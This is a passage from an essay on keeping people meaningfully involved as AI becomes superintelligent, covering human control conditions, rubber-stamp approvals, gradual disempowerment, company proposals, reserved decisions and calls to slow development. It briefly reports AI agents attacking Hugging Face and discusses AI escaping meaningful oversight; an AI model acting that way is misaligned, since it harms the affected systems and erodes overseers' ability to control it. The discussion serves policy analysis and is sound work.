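A popular compromise is for people to supply the values and AI to work out how to achieve them. A town might ask for fewer road deaths, and the AI would design the traffic system. People would then keep the moral decisions and still benefit from the AI's greater skill. Licklider proposed a similar division of labour.

But choosing the means also involves values. The AI could reduce road deaths by lowering speed limits, by stopping people over 80 from driving, or by closing the high street to cars. Each option puts the burden on different people. The town could tell the AI which burdens it thinks are fair, but a detailed plan might involve thousands of such choices.

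People also find out what they value by considering the options. A couple looking for a house may start out wanting a big garden and a short commute. After visiting 15 houses, they realise that they care more about a sunny kitchen and living near one partner's mother. If an AI had chosen the house that best matched their original list, they would have ended up with one that suited them less well.

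A superintelligence might avoid that mistake by predicting what they would want after the 15 visits. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something like this for humanity as a whole, with a superintelligence acting on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. If an AI could predict this accurately, it would learn little from asking people about their values, and people would no longer be needed even to set the goals.

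Predicting a choice is different from making it. A woman may know exactly how her husband will vote, but she can't cast his vote. If a patient is awake, a doctor must ask her before operating, even if he is sure she would agree. If she is unconscious, he can go by what she would have wanted. Her consent gives him permission to operate, whereas his prediction is only evidence that she would consent.

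This is a strong reply, but it is only an argument for people having the final say. The couple could keep the right to reject the AI's choice of house and never have a reason to use it.

A person may also have no single set of values for an AI to predict. She might want one thing after a year of reading philosophy and another after a year of nursing the dying. To predict her "considered" values, the AI would need to know which kind of reflection counts, which is itself a question about values. She would have a good claim to answer that question herself, though the AI could probably predict her answer too.

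### An official who can't follow the plan

The right to decide is of little use to someone who can't influence what the system does. Campaigners made this point about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention, and called for "meaningful human control" over them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing, which they think also apply to civilian systems.

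A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, so that it would act differently if these changed. It can give the right answer without meeting this condition. For example, one program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

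The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand both what it can do and what effects it might have, and that others may hold them responsible. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commanders are responsible for how it behaves, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though everyone means well.

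Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack can be in full control of it, which is why she is to blame.

Suppose an official has to approve a superintelligent system's plan for a river that supplies 3 million people. The plan controls every sluice and sets the price of water in every district for 20 years, and nobody can follow the calculations behind it.

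The official can partly test whether the system meets the tracking condition. She can tell it that small farms must not bear the losses in a drought, or that a village on its map no longer exists, and see whether the plan changes. She doesn't need to follow the calculations to do this, just as a driver can check the steering without understanding the engine. But she can only test for reasons she has thought of, and she may not be able to tell whether the new plan protects the farms.

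Tracing is a bigger problem. The official may accept that people will blame her if the taps run dry, but she, or someone else who accepts responsibility, must also be able to understand what the system can do and what its plan might lead to. An engineer could probably understand an ordinary computer model that well, but perhaps nobody could understand a superintelligence that well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system without such a person is not under meaningful human control, however intelligent and responsive to reasons it is.

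By this standard, a superintelligence could manage the river exactly as the public wanted and still not be under human control. There is a reason to keep the standard even if it seems too strict. The tracing condition is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify someone to blame. Without such a person, the public would be relying on the system to keep responding to the right reasons, and might not find out that it had stopped until the water supply failed.

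### When approval becomes a formality

People can keep the right to refuse long after they have stopped using it. In Britain a bill needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused since Queen Anne in 1708. A king who refused today would cause a constitutional crisis, so he doesn't decide anything by giving his assent.

*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains why having a human operator somewhere in a weapon's chain of command isn't enough for meaningful human control. Operators often have incomplete information and little time, and tend to accept what the system proposes. Officials who approve AI decisions could end up in a similar position. An official who had to approve 400 plans in a 40-hour week would have six minutes for each. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes a similar point about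 people who supervise systems that work on a much larger scale and much faster than they can.

More time wouldn't help an official who has no acceptable alternative, like the medical director of a hospital without radiologists. The official could come to distrust the river plan and still sign it, because her own staff's plan would leave a district without water.

An official who approves every plan an AI system proposes may still be doing her job, because the plans may all be good. Whether her approval means anything depends on how she would respond to a bad one. Her approval is a formality if she would sign a plan to drain a reservoir she had promised to protect. If she would catch that but miss a subtle flaw, her approval is a safeguard against obvious errors, but it wouldn't justify telling the public that she had checked the plan.

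Some laws already require human involvement. Danaher discusses a European directive, since replaced, that gave people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. He doubts that human review can solve the problem he describes, because if nobody can interpret the algorithm, the reviewer can't either. If only specialists can interpret it, citizens and judges have to trust them, which replaces rule by algorithms with rule by experts. Even specialists might not be able to interpret a superintelligence.

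A formal approval can even do harm. It may reassure the public that someone has checked a decision when nobody really has, and it may leave an official to take the blame for a failure she could not have prevented.

### Gradual disempowerment

In all these cases, people could in principle choose how far to defer to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could take that choice away, even if no AI ever disobeyed an instruction or tried to seize power.

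Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to paying workers, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output. Companies therefore have to attract workers and please customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded largely by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. They think AI could put every government in that position.

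Suppose two shipping companies use equally good AI systems. At one, managers approve every large contract, which takes a week. The other lets its AI sign contracts immediately and wins most of the customers. The slower company must either do the same or shrink. People then lose their part in the decision, even if the managers want to stay involved and both AI systems do exactly what their owners ask. Countries would face similar pressure if slower human decisions put them at a military disadvantage.

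Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which could make governments less likely to step in. Even if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for money, and it would no longer need the taxes on their work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

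Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this scenario for treating technology as the main force in history and underestimating how people would respond. He argues that it includes the feedback that would speed up the loss of human influence but leaves out the feedback that would slow it down. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise and come into conflict over AI, perhaps before it is capable enough to replace them. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social change caused by the expectation of such AI.

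His view has some historical support. Many countries have banned child labour and required companies to test new medicines, although any one company could have gained by employing children or skipping the tests. A law requiring human approval of large contracts would similarly bind both shipping companies, but not their foreign competitors, so competition between countries is harder to control.

Jedlička is less fair in suggesting that Kulveit and colleagues ignore opposition. They discuss how people might use the state and culture to protect their influence, and why those efforts could fail. And past resistance often succeeded because the people resisting were needed. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who can run the factory without its workers.

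His point about timing is stronger. People could act while employers, armies and tax offices still need them. But they might see little reason to, because the early stages could look like prosperity. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

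## Proposals for keeping people in the partnership

Several of the most detailed plans for keeping people involved come from the companies building the most capable AI. These companies could carry out their plans, but they also have a commercial interest in how the plans sound.

### Superintelligence that serves people

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) building AI systems that are far better than people in one field, such as medicine or energy, and restricting their autonomy. In a version for Project Syndicate, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he writes that such AI must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity". Albergotti reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025) that Microsoft is willing to give up some capability to keep AI under human control.

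Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. He says it correctly diagnosed 85 per cent of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, on which doctors "max out at about 20%". The comparison is unfair to the doctors, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI. Microsoft also tested the doctors and the system separately, so we can't tell whether a doctor would improve the system's diagnoses. Suleyman says humanist AI will support human roles, but his main example is a system that does a central part of a doctor's job on its own.

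Limiting each AI system to one field helps people keep authority more than it helps them contribute. People might have more to decide between fields. If a hospital's medical AI recommends ten new scanners while its energy AI recommends cutting electricity use by a third, somebody has to choose, because neither system covers both questions. The hospital could also switch off one system and keep the others running. But the limit doesn't give people more to do within a field. If an AI reads scans better than a radiologist, she can't add more to its reports just because it can't draft a contract.

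Suleyman wants AI to remain "subordinate", but he doesn't explain how to achieve this. His proposal depends on the limits on AI holding, and he admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer about how to guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter. He also accepts that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants everyone to have a superintelligence of their own. His July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, contrasts this with a future in which AI is centrally directed to automate all valuable work and people live "on a dole of its output". The personal system would know its user deeply, partly through glasses that see and hear what the user does, and would help with whatever goals the user chose. The letter doesn't describe a system that could do this.

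Suppose a woman tells such a system that she wants a community garden on her street. It finds a site, persuades the council, designs the beds and recruits volunteers. The garden was her idea and she could have stopped it at any time, but she acted as a patron and may not know why the beans are by the wall. She could have asked the system to teach her to design the garden, and a good one would have taught her. But the trials of AI tutors suggest that many people take the finished answer when it is available, and Zuckerberg's letter includes no plan to encourage them to learn instead.

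Personal assistants also do little to settle shared decisions. If her neighbours want to use the site for parking, their AI systems can bargain with hers, but someone still has to decide whose wishes count for more. And Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so its interests may differ from the user's.

### Products designed for joint work

Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in 2025, blames part of the problem on how people communicate with AI. Its *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026, argues that people get pushed out of the work "because the interface has no room for them". With an ordinary chatbot, a person types a request and waits. Meanwhile, the AI can't see what the person is doing, and it takes in nothing new while it answers. The company compares this to settling a crucial disagreement by email.

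Its alternative handles sound, video and text in 200-millisecond slices, taking in one slice while producing another. This lets the AI speak while it listens, so a user can ask it to interrupt whenever they say something wrong or write a bug. Because careful reasoning takes longer than 200 milliseconds, the company uses two models. A fast one keeps talking to the user and passes harder problems, with the whole conversation so far, to a slower one in the background. The fast model works the results into the conversation when they arrive.

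In the company's own tests, the system took 0.40 seconds to respond when its turn came to speak, and the fastest rival took 0.57 seconds. It scored 77.8 for handling interruptions and background speech, while the best rival scored 54.3. On a test of intelligence and following spoken instructions, it scored 43.4, while an OpenAI model that had time to reason scored 48.5. None of these tests measured whether a person and the system did better together than the system alone, or whether the person understood the result.

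Live conversation could plausibly improve understanding, since participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment caught some of an AI's mistakes by questioning it. But in this design the slower model does the hard reasoning, and the faster one describes it to the user. The fast model's explanation might be fluent but not match how the slow one reached its answer. In May the company also offered $100,000 grants for work on open problems, including how AI can explain complex work so that people understand it and how people can steer an agent during a long task (*Announcing Interactivity Research Grants*, 2026).

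A better interface helps only if the person has something to communicate. Correspondence chess players have days to exchange ideas with an engine over each move, but seem to add very little. *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), Thinking Machines' mission statement, says AI needs no human participation to advance rapidly in chess or mathematics, because the goals are fixed and no relevant knowledge is hidden. It argues that most work is different. A shopkeeper rearranging her shelves knows things about her customers that she has never written down, and she learns more every day. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning in 1945.

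This is a strong argument for human contribution, and it fits the cue model, in which people keep helping as long as the AI lacks enough of their evidence. But the interface that lets the shopkeeper contribute also lets the AI watch and listen to her all day, so it will pick up much of the knowledge that makes her contribution valuable. Her contribution would stay valuable only if she kept learning things from the work that the AI couldn't learn by watching.

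Thinking Machines proposes that organisations own and adapt their models, so that an outside supplier can't absorb their knowledge and sell it to everyone. That would protect an organisation from its supplier, but not an employee from the organisation's owner, who could train a model on her work and then dismiss her. Thinking Machines' example of Toyota is more encouraging. In 2014 the carmaker brought expert craftsmen back to its automated production lines because the manager in charge believed that people needed the knowledge and skill to teach the machines. This supports having people keep up their skills, although a superintelligence might not need them as teachers.

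The company says measuring what people and AI accomplish together is too complex for a lab to do alone. It could still start by randomly assigning a customer's staff to work with or without the AI, then comparing both groups' results with those of the AI working alone.

Thinking Machines had promised a wider release of its interaction system by the end of 2026. In November it unveiled a model with a different emphasis, Inkling 2 Small, which it trained on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. The model has no audio and isn't fully tuned for conversation, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. One such model doesn't mean the company has given up on collaboration, and users can customise it. But even a lab founded on human-AI collaboration apparently has to compete on how well its AI works alone.

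### Brain implants and other enhancements

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly in the hope that people could keep up with AI by merging with it. Researchers have measured how fast people can communicate through implants, mostly in people who can no longer speak clearly. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman with motor neurone disease communicated at 62 words a minute through an implant by trying to speak, though the computer got about one word in four wrong. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported 97.5 per cent accuracy for a man with the same disease, who conversed at about 32 words a minute.

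| Way of communicating | Words per minute | Time for 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, Card and colleagues | 32 | 9 minutes |
| Implant, Willett and colleagues | 62 | 5 minutes |
| Ordinary conversation | about 160 | 2 minutes |
| AI in the persuasion experiments | over 15,000 | about 1 second |

The implants are a huge improvement for these patients, but a healthy person would communicate more slowly with one. Later implants may be faster, but this kind records the brain's attempts to move the muscles of speech, so it probably can't go much faster than speech. A faster implant would have to read thoughts before they become words, which is much harder.

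The brain may be the slowest part of the connection anyway. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people act on only about 10 bits of information per second in tasks from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, although their senses take in about a billion. Bostrom similarly argued in *Superintelligence* that our eyes already deliver data very quickly, and that sending in more wouldn't make people think faster unless the parts of the brain that make sense of it also improved.

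If engineers did overcome these limits, the machine part of the combined mind would soon do nearly all the thinking. If a chess player's brain were connected to an engine so smoothly that its moves felt like her own ideas, she would play far better than any unaided person, but she would be playing the engine's moves. Engelbart might have counted the two as one system, but if the engine would have chosen the same moves without her, the connection hasn't given her a way to contribute.

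Her authority might also become less secure. A person who reads an AI's advice on a screen knows where it came from. If an implant delivered that advice as a feeling of certainty, she might not be able to tell her own judgement from the implant's, or from the effects of an update by its manufacturer.

Genetic enhancement avoids that problem but is slow. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing among ten embryos, with the genetic predictors then available, would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Better predictors could increase the gain, but the child would still take about 20 years to grow up, while AI systems now improve noticeably within months.

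### Reserving decisions for people

People could keep authority over certain decisions by law, even where an AI would decide better. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The European Union's AI Act covers a more routine case. Once the relevant rules apply, two competent people will have to confirm a match from certain remote face-recognition systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

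A required signature can easily become a formality. A more serious scheme might work like this:

- **Which decisions.** The law reserves decisions that nobody could reverse within a year, that take away someone's liberty, home or essential services, or that make an AI system harder to overrule. The AI handles everything else, and people check a random sample.
- **How much time.** A panel has 30 days for each reserved decision and considers no more than two at once. If it needs longer, the existing arrangements continue.
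- **What independent advice.** A separate public body pays a team of specialists to look for faults, using an AI from a different developer. The people affected can put their case to the panel.
- **A real alternative.** The organisation keeps a workable plan that its staff could carry out without the AI, and tests it every year.

Nobody has tested this scheme. It would help most with authority, since the panel could refuse a plan without causing a disaster. It would help with understanding only as far as the specialists could follow the AI's reasoning, and a second AI might share the first one's mistakes.

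The delay also has a cost. Let p be the chance that a plan has a serious fault, q the chance that the panel catches it, L the loss if nobody does, D the number of days the panel takes and c the cost of each day. Leaving aside the panel's pay and any good plans it rejects, waiting saves money on average if

p × q × L > D × c.

Suppose an AI proposes rebuilding a port, and the panel needs thirty days to review the plan. Each day's delay costs £1 million, a serious fault would cost £5 billion, and the panel would catch half of such faults. The review is worth its £30 million cost if more than 1.2 per cent of such plans have a serious fault. If a better AI makes serious faults in only 0.1 per cent of plans, the review saves an expected £2.5 million, which justifies only two and a half days' delay.

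Now suppose a rival port abroad lets its AI start work immediately, and shipping companies sign contracts with whichever port will be ready first. A day's delay might then cost £10 million instead of £1 million. The fault rate needed to justify a 30-day delay rises to 12 per cent, even though the panel is as good as before. A national law couldn't make the foreign port wait.

The calculation counts only the faults that people catch. Families who would lose their homes to the new port may reasonably want the decision made by people who have to answer to them, even if the panel never finds a fault. A country could choose to spend the £30 million for that reason, as it already spends money on courts and elections. That choice would be harder to justify if the delay caused deaths.

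A company that is alone in reserving decisions for people can lose business to competitors. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist the military's pressure. If either company accepted the terms Anthropic had rejected, the refusal would have changed the military's supplier but would not have kept the decision to fire in human hands.

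### Slowing development

If every developer slowed down at once, each would lose less by waiting. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They said their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, according to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By the time Willison (2026) wrote about the letter in August, it had 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

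The letter calls for a way to slow down but doesn't say when to use it. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His two reasons were that, in the previous few months, AI had increasingly been helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

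Amodei proposed three steps, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

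The evaluators were the only part a company could provide on its own. Anthropic committed to them in the essay, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests one limit of such access, since much of the best evidence stayed unpublished. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

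Slowing down could help people understand AI models, though it wouldn't improve what people contribute to any particular decision. How much it helps depends on how quickly researchers can study models and how quickly companies release them. Suppose researchers need 18 months to study a generation of models properly, and companies release a new generation every 6 months. Each release leaves the researchers another 12 months behind. If companies slowed to one release a year, researchers would still fall another 6 months behind each time. To catch up at that pace, they would have to study models faster or learn most of what they needed from a few models. Amodei is hopeful about this, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

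He mostly means understanding how AI systems work and whether they are safe. An official would still have to understand a river plan, and hospitals would still need people who can read scans. A year or two is too short to train a radiologist, but it might be long enough to pass a law on reserved decisions or start comparing trainees who learn with and without AI.

Some critics accept the case for slowing down but don't trust the people proposing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race for market share is likely to end badly. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote. A limit on progress could preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead. Karpf's main objection is that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. An agreement among a few executives on the pace of AI would give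 everyone else more time without giving them more authority over what happens.

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If China kept developing AI while American companies slowed down, Americans might lose influence over how people use the technology. Amodei takes that risk seriously and wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that democratic countries keep their lead during a slowdown. But the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Chip restrictions would make it safer for the United States to slow down, but they also give China a reason not to cooperate, and the third step fails without China.

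Musk endorsed the essay but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That would give the public more time to adapt, but it would do less to improve understanding. It could also widen the power gap between people inside the companies, who could use the most capable systems, and everyone else.

Others think pacing is too weak. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. Unlike the other proposals, this one would give the public a say in whether superintelligence is built. A ban faces the same difficulty with countries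 that refuse to join, and it would also delay any cures or other benefits superintelligence could bring.
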